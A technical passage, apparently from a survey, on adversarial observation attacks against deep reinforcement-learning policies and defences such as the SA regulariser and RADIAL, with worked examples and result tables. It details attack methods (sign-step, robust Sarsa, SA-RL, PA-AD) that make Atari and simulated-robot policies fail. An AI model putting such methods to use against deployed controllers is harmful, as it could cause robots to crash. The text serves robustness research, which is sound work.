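Suppose the policy π is fixed and the adversary wants to make its return as low as possible. Write $\tilde V_\pi(s)$ for the expected return from s under the worst adversary. Zhang and colleagues prove that it satisfies a Bellman equation with one new element, a minimum over the perturbation set:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_\pi(s')\bigr]$$

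Only the policy uses the observation ŝ; the transition and the reward use the true state. In the corridor with ε = 0.6 m, we can calculate the worst-case values backwards from the doorway. At 3 m, the adversary can report 2.4 m, which sends the robot down the stairs, so the value is −10 instead of 10. At 2 m, a low reading makes the robot drive on to 3 m, which is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, while a reading of 2.6 m makes it turn into the wall at once, which is worth −10. The adversary picks the lower value, −10. At 1 m, where the robot starts, every permitted reading makes it drive on, so the worst-case return is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, compared with 8.1 without an adversary. With ε = 0.4 m, no permitted reading changes the robot's action at these three positions, so the return stays at 8.1.

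The equation has this familiar form because the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP. The adversary's actions are the observations it can report, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. A large penalty rules out reports from outside B(s). By standard MDP theory, there is a single deterministic rule for choosing reports that is worst for the agent from every starting state. Applying the equation repeatedly also converges, because each round multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most γ. McMahan and colleagues extend this construction to attacks on actions, rewards and the state itself, and show that an attacker who knows the environment and the policy can compute the best attack in polynomial time.

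### The three-state example

Choosing a good policy is much harder than attacking a fixed one. Zhang and colleagues show why with an environment of three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and two actions. One action stays in the current state, and the other moves from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ or from S₃ to S₁. The reward is 1 for moving from S₁ or staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. The adversary may report any state at any time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

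Without an adversary, the best policy moves in S₁ and stays in S₂ and S₃. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any state. The adversary can reduce this to zero by reporting S₂ when the true state is S₁, and S₁ otherwise. The agent then moves in S₂ and S₃ until it reaches S₁, where it stays forever and earns nothing.

Six of the eight deterministic policies stay when they observe one state and move when they observe another, so the adversary can trigger the wrong action in every state and keep the return at zero. The other two ignore the observation, so the adversary cannot affect them. The table gives the return from each starting state.

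| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary policy, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, worst adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with probability ½ each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

Tossing a fair coin earns half a point per step on average, whatever the adversary reports. The adversary knows the policy's probabilities but cannot foresee the outcome of the toss. No deterministic policy does at least as well from all three states, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is as good as any random one. The advantage of randomising is limited, however, because always staying is worth twice as much as the coin toss from S₂ and S₃. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang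 and colleagues found the result unsurprising, since randomising generally helps in a zero-sum game.

The example also shows that there may be no policy that is optimal in the usual sense of being best from every state. This holds for memoryless policies, the kind used in the standard theory. The adversary can pick any one state and report it at every step, so a policy that reacts differently to different reports can do no better than one that chooses to stay with the same probability whatever is reported. From S₂ and S₃, the best probability is 1, which gives a value of 100. From S₁, a probability of 1 gives 0 and the best is about 0.9, which gives 60.7, so no single probability is best from all three states.

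Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with memory might avoid this result. Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same example to prove that they do not. A policy that is best from every state would have to earn 100 from S₃, so it could never move when in S₃. It would also have to earn something from S₁, so it must at some point have a chance of moving when the adversary truthfully reports S₁ at every step. When the true state is S₃, the adversary can produce the same history by reporting S₁ at every step. The policy would then sometimes move out of S₃ and lose reward, so it cannot be best from every state.

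The difficulty disappears once the starting state, or the probability of each starting state, is fixed. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, some policy with memory then has the highest worst-case return. If the agent always starts in S₁, it can move once and then stay, which gives the full return of 100 without using any observations. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying is best and gives an average return of 66.7. An adversary that always reports S₁ reveals nothing, so if the agent also cannot see its rewards, its expected reward per step is two thirds of a point for staying and one third for moving.

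The same thing happened in a test on the Atari game Freeway, played over 12 decisions. From the usual start, one fixed sequence of actions was optimal, so no perturbation could do harm. Observations mattered only when the game started at random from one of two similar screens and the adversary could present one as the other. The value was then 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when the policy and the adversary both had memory, and 0.759 when neither did. A policy that scores well under attack may therefore have learned to do without its observations, particularly if every episode starts the same way.

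### A bound on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return a given policy can lose. It depends on how much a perturbation can change the policy's action probabilities, which they measure by the total variation distance:

$$D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr)=\tfrac12\sum_a\bigl|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid\hat s)\bigr|$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two distributions have no action in common. If a policy drives with probability 0.7 on one reading and 0.6 on another, and otherwise turns, the distance is 0.1. The theorem is

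$$\max_s\bigl\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\bigr\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr)$$

$$\alpha=2\Bigl[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Bigr]\max|R|$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so α is 2 × 9,901 = 19,802. No value in such a task can exceed 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound reaches 100 at a distance of 100/19,802, or about 0.005, so it is uninformative if a perturbation can shift the action probabilities by more than half a percentage point. For a deterministic policy, the distance is always 0 or 1, so the bound is uninformative if a perturbation can change the action in even one state.

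A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether γ/(1 − γ) could replace γ/(1 − γ)², which would cut α to 200. A simple case shows that it could not. Suppose an agent on a ledge earns 1 for every step it stays there, and one wrong action makes it fall and earn nothing from then on. Without perturbations it never makes a mistake, and its value is 100. If perturbed observations give it a 0.005 chance of the wrong action at each step, its value drops to 0.995/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 66.6, a loss of 33.4. The smaller constant would allow a loss of only 1, while the published one allows 99. The published bound is about three times the actual loss here, but most of its size reflects a real danger, because a small chance of an irreversible mistake recurs at every step.

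The maximum over all states weakens the bound further. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of magnitude up to 10, α is 1,820. Some positions always lie within ε of the 2.5 m threshold, so the distance is 1 and the bound is 1,820, even for a robot that visits only 1, 2 and 3 m and never makes a mistake.

The theorem can still guide training. The constant α depends only on the task, so changing the policy can lower the bound only by reducing the distance, and the possible loss falls to zero as the distance does. Researchers can also estimate the distance from the policy alone, without simulating an attack over an episode. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on this kind of distance to the training objective, summing it over the states the agent visits instead of taking the maximum over all states.

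A policy with a small distance can still be poor, because the theorem only compares its value under attack with its value without the attack. In the three-state example, the policy that always stays has a distance of zero and loses nothing under attack, but its value from S₁ is zero. The penalty therefore has to be balanced against the ordinary reward, and the two conflict in tasks like the corridor, where the right action changes abruptly.

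### Comparison with partially observable MDPs

Research on imperfect sensors is much older than the SA-MDP, and its standard model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP). *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP as an MDP with an added set of observations and a function Z that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

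From these probabilities, the agent can compute how likely each state is, as well as which states are possible. Suppose the corridor robot is equally likely to be at 2 m or 3 m, and the sensor reads 2.6 m with probability 0.1 at 2 m and 0.4 at 3 m. After that reading, the chance that the robot is at 3 m is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8. Turning has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the robot should turn. An SA-MDP specifies only that both positions are possible, and in the worst case turning earns −10. If engineers know how often a sensor makes each error, they cannot include that information in a perturbation set.

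Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a POMDP cannot describe their setting, because fixed observation probabilities cannot capture the worst case. This is correct for any single POMDP, as the three-state example shows. The adversary that ruined the best ordinary policy reported S₂ in S₁, and S₁ in the other two states. An agent that knew this rule could move when it saw S₂ and stay when it saw S₁, and would earn the full 100 from every state. But if the adversary switched to honest reports, the same agent would stay in S₁ forever and earn nothing. The worst adversary depends on the policy, so no observation probabilities chosen in advance can represent it.

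That claim is too strong as a statement about POMDP methods in general. Zhang and colleagues themselves proved in 2021 that the agent's problem becomes an ordinary POMDP once the adversary is fixed, with Z(ŝ|s) equal to the probability that the adversary reports ŝ in state s. They describe the SA-MDP as a kind of "robust" POMDP, in which the policy must handle a set of observation probabilities. On their grid with traps, a standard POMDP solver found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the adversary's effect. But that adversary was fixed, and one designed against the eight-state policy might do more damage.

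Kraske and colleagues work with such a set directly. They start from a nominal Z and ask how far its probabilities can deviate before the worst-case value of a given policy falls below a chosen threshold. In one version, the worst case is a single wrong Z that holds throughout, as with a sensor that has lost its calibration. In the other, the deviation can vary with the history. They also call their set a ball, but it limits how far the probabilities can move from Z, whereas a norm ball limits how far the readings themselves can move. A sensor that is wrong by a metre once in a thousand readings has probabilities close to those of a perfect sensor, but its wrong readings fall far outside any small norm ball.

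Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the worst-case problem, the SA-MDP, is always equivalent to a partially observable game between two players, in which the adversary sees everything and the agent sees only the perturbed observations. They can therefore compute near-optimal policies with existing methods, but only for problems much shorter than the simulated hopper, whose episodes have up to 1,000 decisions. A randomly generated game with 10 decisions and 3.1 million states took about 37 minutes on one processor core, and every two additional decisions multiplied the time by 20 to 30.

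Better software is unlikely to remove this obstacle, because McMahan and colleagues show that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, even when neither the agent nor the attacker can use memory. The difficulty comes from false observations. If the agent always sees the true state and the attacker can corrupt only actions, rewards or the state itself, computing the best defence in a fixed-length task takes only polynomial time.

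## Finding the worst observation inside the ball

A computer can find the worst adversary exactly for a fixed policy in a corridor or a small grid, but for a neural network that takes 28,224 pixels as input, researchers can only search the ball for harmful observations. Each attack they find gives only an upper bound on the worst-case return, so a weak search makes the policy look more robust than it is. Since 2017, stronger searches have repeatedly caused large drops in return for policies that earlier searches had barely affected.

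### The sign step on Atari games

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method, previously used on image classifiers, to policies that play Atari games. They used the policy's preferred action as the correct label, which assumes that the policy already plays well. If the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to moving the paddle up, the loss is −log 0.9. The attack shifts every pixel in the direction that raises this loss, which makes the policy less likely to move the paddle up.

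Deep Q-network (DQN) policies needed an extra step. A DQN estimates the value of each action and always takes the action with the highest value. A tiny change to the input normally leaves that choice the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to change the input. For the attack only, the values were turned into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its value. Two actions worth 2 and 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and these shift smoothly as the input changes.

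Huang and colleagues compared the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. To give all three a comparable budget, they started from a perturbation η that changes every one of the d inputs by ε, and used its size in each norm as the limit:

$$\|\eta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad \|\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt{d},\qquad \|\eta\|_1\le\varepsilon d$$

An input of 84 × 84 × 4 has d = 28,224. With ε = 0.001 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the limits are as follows:

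| Norm | Limit | How the attack spends it |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.001 for each pixel | It moves every pixel by 0.001, up or down |
| ℓ2 | 0.168 for the whole input | It moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient |
| ℓ1 | 28.2 for the whole input | It moves the most influential pixels as far as they can go, about 28 of them if each crosses the full range from black to white |

Matching the budgets in this way does not make the attacks equally strong. The ℓ1 ball contains the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ∞ ball, so a perfect search of the ℓ1 ball would do at least as much harm as a perfect search of either of the others. In the experiments, the ℓ1 attack reduced scores the most for a given ε.

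In Pong, the ℓ1 attack drew a second ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point. The game ball covers only a few pixels, and the policy's choice depends heavily on where they are, so an attack that can change a few pixels completely does the most damage by changing those. Someone watching the screen would see two balls, so a small ℓ1 norm ball can contain a semantic change.

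By contrast, the ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.001 often cut the score by half or more while changing no pixel by more than about a quarter of a grey level. This shows how sensitive these networks are. However, storing the image with 8 bits per pixel rounds such small changes away, so an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the program rescales them and before they reach the network, rather than tamper with an image file.

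Rounding to whole grey levels would not have protected the policies from an attack that changes pixels by a full level. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked ordinary DQN policies with ten steps of projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by at most one grey level. The average score fell from 21 to −21 in Pong (the highest and lowest possible scores), from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist.

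Huang and colleagues also tried attacking without access to the policy. They trained a second policy on the same game, computed perturbations for it, and applied them to the first policy's observations. These perturbations did less damage, especially when the second policy was trained with a different algorithm, but in most games they still lowered the score considerably. The ℓ1 attack remained almost as effective, perhaps because any policy that plays Pong well has to track the ball.

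### Aiming at the worst action

Making the preferred action less likely is a crude goal for an attack because it ignores the values of the other actions. Suppose a policy prefers an action with value 9 over two others with values 8.5 and −10. An attack that lowers the probability of the first action may only push the policy to the second, which reduces the value by 0.5, while pushing it to the third would reduce the value by 19.

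Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, designed their attack to make the worst action more likely. They identified this action using the critic, a network that many algorithms train alongside the policy to predict returns. Their best attack computed a gradient towards the worst action, tried several random step lengths along it, and kept the observation that led to the lowest-valued action.

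They tested it on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It did more damage than the sign step of Huang and colleagues, but so did a much simpler attack that tried random observations near the true one and kept the worst. The tasks have only four and two inputs respectively, so a modest number of guesses covers the ball quite well, but the same number could not cover the ball around an Atari screen.

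An attacker may not need a critic at all. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, assumes that a good policy's probabilities rise with the values of the actions, following the softmax function. If so, the policy's own probabilities already rank the actions from best to worst. The attack then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

$$-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

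The logarithm is most negative for actions that have low probability under the policy in the true state, so the sum is largest when the perturbed policy gives those actions high probability. Wang compared this goal with the two older ones, lowering the probability of the best action and raising that of the worst, with seven steps of projected gradient descent for each. All three almost disabled ordinary policies in three Atari games, while random perturbations did little. The choice of goal mattered only against policies trained to resist attack.

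For continuous actions, such as the torques of the simulated hopper, Zhang and colleagues found an error in how Pattanaik and colleagues used the critic. The original formula valued the misled action at the false observation instead of the true state. Suppose the corridor robot is at 2 m and the false reading is 2.6 m, so that it turns. Turning is worth 10 at 2.6 m but −10 at 2 m. A search that uses the first number will discard this reading as harmless, although it crashes the robot. The corrected search is

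$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} Q\bigl(s,\pi(\hat s)\bigr)$$

where the true state s stays fixed and only the observation ŝ varies.

Even the corrected attack needs a good critic that estimates the value of each action, and some training algorithms do not provide one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which most of the later experiments use, fits only the value V(s) of each state. An attacker can look for the observation with the lowest V, but showing the robot that observation does not necessarily make it act badly, because V measures how well the robot would do if it were really in that state.

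In the corridor with ε = 0.6 m, this attack leaves the return at 8.1, while the worst adversary for the same ball lowers it to −9. When the robot is at 2 m, the permitted reading with the lowest value is 1.4 m, the one furthest from the charging bay, and the robot correctly drives on. At 3 m, the lowest-valued readings are past the doorway, near the stairs, so the robot turns, which is also correct.

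### Attacks that do not need the training critic

To avoid these problems, Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that do not use the critic from training. The first, maximal action difference (MAD), looks for the observation that changes the policy's output the most. Many policies for simulated robots draw each action from a normal distribution whose centre μ depends on the observation and whose spread does not. For such a policy, the search is

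$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\bigr)$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes the spread, so the formula measures how far the centre moves relative to the policy's usual variation. An ordinary gradient search that starts at the true state cannot leave that point, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. The method therefore adds random noise to each step.

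This attack follows from the bound on the lost return and has the same weakness, since the largest change in an action is not always the most harmful.

The other attack, robust Sarsa (RS), estimates the missing action values from the steps the policy takes. After each step, it adjusts a network to bring the estimate Q(s, a) closer to the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. (Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) In a network trained this way, a slight change in the action can change the estimate greatly even though the real outcome would hardly differ. The gradients then point the search in the wrong direction. RS therefore adds a penalty for the largest change in the estimate within a small ball around each action, and uses the resulting smoother estimate in the corrected search.

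Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on ordinary PPO policies in simulations of the hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The table gives the ℓ∞ radii and the average returns over 50 episodes.

| Figure and radius | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | RS and MAD combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
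| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

Random noise reduced the hopper's return by 8%, and the strongest attack reduced it by 77%, with the same limit on how far each reading could change. For the walker, the reductions were 3% and 80%. The strongest attack reduced the humanoid's return by 83%. Its return was slightly higher with noise than without, probably because of a few early falls in the unperturbed runs, whose returns varied far more.

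The walker also shows how a weak search can make a policy look more robust than it is. Random noise, the critic attack and MAD each left the walker with at least 96% of its return, but the robust Sarsa attack removed four fifths of it.

### Training the adversary

All the attacks so far choose each observation separately. Even with a perfect action-value function, they can miss the most harmful perturbations, because the function gives the return that follows if the policy reads its sensors correctly from the next step on. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a slow, safe route or by a fast one along a ledge. With accurate readings the ledge is the better route, so an attack guided by action values pushes the robot onto the safe one, which only delays it slightly. An adversary that plans ahead lets the robot take the ledge and falsifies its position there. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun,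 Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls the step-by-step attacks myopic for this reason, and proves that in some tasks they miss the strongest adversary.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a second neural network as the adversary, using reinforcement learning because it accounts for later consequences. At each step, the adversary receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program adds to the state and clips to the ball. The policy acts on the result, and the adversary receives the negative of the policy's reward. Over many episodes, the adversary learns which perturbations lead to low returns later. It doesn't need the policy's gradients because the policy is part of its environment. Later papers call this attack SA-RL.

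The learned adversary beat every earlier attack it was tested against. Robust Sarsa, one of those attacks, had made two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah, nearly stop, which left them with small positive returns. The learned adversary made them run backwards, and their returns became negative.

This attack's weakness is that the adversary has to choose more numbers as observations get larger. It chooses 11 at each step for the hopper, but 28,224 for an Atari game. Sun and colleagues' PA-AD attack reduces this problem by splitting the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director is trained with reinforcement learning and decides only what to make the policy do. If the policy always takes its top-ranked action, the director just names one of the game's actions, of which there are at most 18. The actor then uses the policy's gradients to find an observation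 in the ball that produces that action.

If the policy is stochastic, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the ball allows. Sun and colleagues prove that a director that learns the most harmful directions, paired with a perfect actor, does as much harm as any adversary could, because at least one worst-case adversary always shifts the probabilities as far as possible in some direction. In practice, both the director and the actor are approximate.

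They compared the attacks on four PPO policies, again averaging over 50 episodes:

| Figure and radius | No attack | Random noise | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

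PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL was largest on Ant, which has 111 inputs, but SA-RL remained stronger on HalfCheetah, which has 17. The Hopper agent that scored 734 under the strongest attack of 2020 appears to be the same one that scored 160 under PA-AD at the same radius.

Random noise hurt the hopper more in this table than in the 2020 experiments, with a return of 2,101 instead of 2,915. The difference is too large to be chance over 50 episodes, so the two experiments may have drawn the noise differently. The gap between random and worst-case perturbations is wide either way, but its exact size depends on how the experimenter defines "random".

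The division of labour made a much bigger difference on Atari. The table gives average scores of DQN policies over 1,000 episodes. The sign-step column uses Huang and colleagues' goal of making the preferred action less likely.

| Game and radius | No attack | Random noise | Sign step | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner, 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
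| Boxing, 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |

In Pong, PA-AD made the agent lose every point with a radius of only a twentieth of a grey level. SA-RL did hardly more damage than random noise. Its best solution is in theory the strongest possible adversary, but it never came close to that solution in the same number of training steps as PA-AD, so it was a poor test of the agent's robustness.

Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs full access to the policy network. This matters when judging whether a real attacker could carry out the attack, but much less when the adversary represents worst-case sensor error, because the gradients then serve only to calculate how bad the worst reading would be.

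### Evaluations in 2026

In 2026, thorough evaluations of robots in MuJoCo rely on the three attacks that have to learn something about the policy first: robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The results of each attack depend heavily on its settings, such as learning rates. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one policy often produce a weak one against another. A researcher who tunes the attacks on an old method and reuses the settings on a new one may therefore report an improvement when the search has only failed to find the worst observations. They trained 2,328 attackers per policy, while earlier papers typically trained 30 to 200.

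The same researchers used equally large populations in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026): 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 robust Sarsa attackers against each policy. They kept the usual radii to make their results comparable with earlier ones. Attacking one policy took about 1,382 processor-hours, and the whole comparison of eight training methods on three tasks took about 33,000. Training one policy took two to three hours of running time.

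Their results do not support relying on any one attack. Across the 24 policies, all trained for robustness, robust Sarsa gave the lowest return for 13, SA-RL for eight and PA-AD for three, though many of the differences were small. Robust Sarsa is the oldest of the three attacks and had the fewest attackers. It gave the lowest return for the most policies even though the researchers had already discarded those that did badly against 40 robust Sarsa attackers.

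Reporting the lowest score from thousands of attackers can also exaggerate the damage, since some scores will be low by luck. Suppose a policy's return has a standard deviation of 500 points across episodes and all 2,328 attackers are equally strong. With 50 episodes per attacker, the lowest average would fall about 250 points below the true one. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, as in this comparison, the error shrinks to about 55 points. That is small compared with the thousands of points an ordinary policy loses under attack, but large enough to change the ranking of training methods with close scores.

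Other evaluations cover more kinds of error but search each one less thoroughly. *RobustRLlib* tests random and adversarial observation errors, as well as changed dynamics, delays and altered scenes, with 273 perturbation settings in all. It runs 20 episodes per condition for each of five training seeds. In the adversarial mode, the program uses the current state to compute a bounded perturbation that counters the policy. Such a benchmark can show which kinds of error hurt a policy most, but its adversarial scores are only upper bounds on the worst-case return, and a longer search might lower them.

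## Training policies to withstand perturbations in the ball

An obvious defence against these attacks is to train the policy on attacked observations, as researchers had done with photographs. This method failed badly when researchers applied it directly to simulated robots and games. Most later methods penalise changes in the policy's actions, train an adversary alongside the policy, estimate worst-case returns, or limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. They all require more computing time, require more experience of the environment, or reduce the return when there is no attack.

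### Attacking a policy while it learns

In 2017, three groups tried the direct approach of training policies on perturbed observations. Mandlekar and colleagues used a weak sign-step attack on a few simple control tasks, Pattanaik and colleagues used their stronger gradient attacks, and Behzadan and Munir perturbed the frames from which a DQN learned to play Atari games. Behzadan and Munir raised the score of an attacked Pong policy from −21 to −5, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this is still far from the maximum of 21.

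In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies while an attack perturbed the observations at either half or all of the training steps. On Humanoid, the policy attacked at half the steps had a return of 234 without an attack, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO. On Walker2d, the return was −11 instead of 4,620. A DQN trained on Pong with half its frames under attack scored 10 without an attack and still lost every point under a ten-step attack.

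The walker's result is odd because training used the weak critic attack, which had lowered a fully trained walker's return by less than 1%. The attack probably has more effect during training because an early policy acts erratically, so even a weak attack can cause mistakes that affect what the policy learns next.

A reinforcement-learning policy collects its own data, and each state it visits depends on its earlier actions, so attacks during training can keep it from the experience it needs. Image classification doesn't have this problem, because the training photographs stay the same whatever the network answers. Suppose the corridor robot has to make three correct decisions to dock, and an attack spoils each one with probability ½. It then docks in only one episode out of eight. In the others it crashes early, so it collects little experience near the doorway, where it could learn that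 turning leads to reward. The shortage is much worse for the hopper, which may have to make 1,000 decisions without falling. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adds that an attack can trap an agent in a poor region of the environment.

Later results suggest that the collapse depends on the training setup. When Zhang and colleagues retested the critic-attack method in 2021, the hopper kept a natural return of 2,755, compared with 174 in the 2020 experiment. The policy was still not robust, because its return under the strongest attack was 291, lower than the 636 of an ordinary policy. So training against a weak attack gives little protection against a strong one, even when the policy can still do its task.

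### Penalising the worst change in action

Zhang and colleagues therefore let the policy collect experience from unperturbed observations and use the perturbation set only when updating the network. For each state the policy visited, their method searches B(s) for the observation that would change the action most, and adds a penalty for that change to the training loss. This penalty, called the state-adversarial (SA) regulariser, follows from the bound on lost return in terms of the total variation distance between action distributions.

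That distance is awkward to compute for most continuous actions, so for PPO they replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A standard inequality, $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, ensures that a small divergence means a small distance. When both distributions are normal, with centres μ(s) and μ(ŝ) and the same covariance Σ, the penalty is

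$$\mathcal{R}_{PPO}=\tfrac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)$$

Suppose a policy samples one torque from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, and the worst observation in the ball moves the mean from 0.2 to 0.5. The penalty for that state is ½ × (0.3/0.5)², or 0.18, so the total variation distance between the two action distributions is at most 0.3; the exact distance is about 0.24. Training minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus κ times the penalty, where κ weights smoothness against reward.

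The MAD attack maximises this same expression, so it mostly tests whether training achieved its objective. Robust Sarsa and the learned adversaries are better tests because they aim to lower the policy's return.

DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, outputs a single action instead of a distribution. Two slightly different actions then have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by imagining that the policy adds a little normal noise to each action. The distance between the two noisy actions is roughly proportional to how far apart the original actions are, so up to a constant factor the penalty is

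$$\mathcal{R}_{DDPG}=\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2$$

For a DQN, the aim is to keep the action with the highest value in the true state, a*, ahead of the others throughout the ball:

$$\mathcal{R}_{DQN}=\sum_s\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\,-c\Bigr\}$$

If the network values another action at 8.9 and a* at only 8.7 for some observation in the ball, the penalty is 0.2. Once a* leads by at least the small margin c everywhere in the ball, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the network.

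### Two ways to search the ball during training

Each penalty contains a maximum over B(s), which cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues offer two approximations for PPO and DDPG.

One way to search the ball for the worst observation is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient search that the MAD attack also uses. Ten steps were enough for PPO, and training took much less than ten times as long because most of the training time is spent simulating the robot. The search may miss the worst observation, so training may minimize a value below the true maximum.

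The other approximation is convex relaxation, which computes a range that must contain each layer's output for every input in the ball. The final range gives an upper bound on the penalty, so lowering the bound also limits the true maximum. The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons copy the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. The tighter method used in these experiments takes a few times as long as running the network normally.

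With either approximation, the radius grows gradually during training. In the PPO experiments, it grew from 0 to ε over the first three quarters of training and then stayed at ε. The table gives each policy's natural return followed by its return under the strongest attack tried. The radii are 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid and 0.05 for Walker2d.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
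| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Attack on half the steps | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
| Attack on every step | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |
| SA penalty, Langevin search | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA penalty, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

The Humanoid policy trained with the Langevin search kept 92% of its return under attack, but the Hopper policy kept only 40%. The Langevin search also did better than convex relaxation against the strongest attack on all three robots, although only relaxation gives a true upper bound.

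In Atari games, relaxation performed better than gradient search. With ε = 1/255, policies trained with either version of the penalty kept the perfect Pong score of 21 under the attack that had made an ordinary DQN lose every point. In Road Runner, the policy trained with relaxation scored 44,732 under attack, compared with 20,402 for the one trained with gradient search.

### Ignoring harmless changes of action

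The SA penalty for a DQN treats every change of action as a fault, even when the new action is almost as good. In RADIAL, a method that Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced, the penalty depends on how much worse the alternative is. Training minimises a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For a DQN, the adversarial loss compares the range of values that each action could receive within the ball:

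$$L_{adv}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y D(y)\,\max\bigl(0,\;\overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12D(y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here a is the action taken and y is an alternative. D(y) is how much better a is than y in the true state, or zero if a is not better. The bars mark the upper and lower limits of each value over the ball. The half of D(y) inside the brackets is the desired safety margin between the two ranges.

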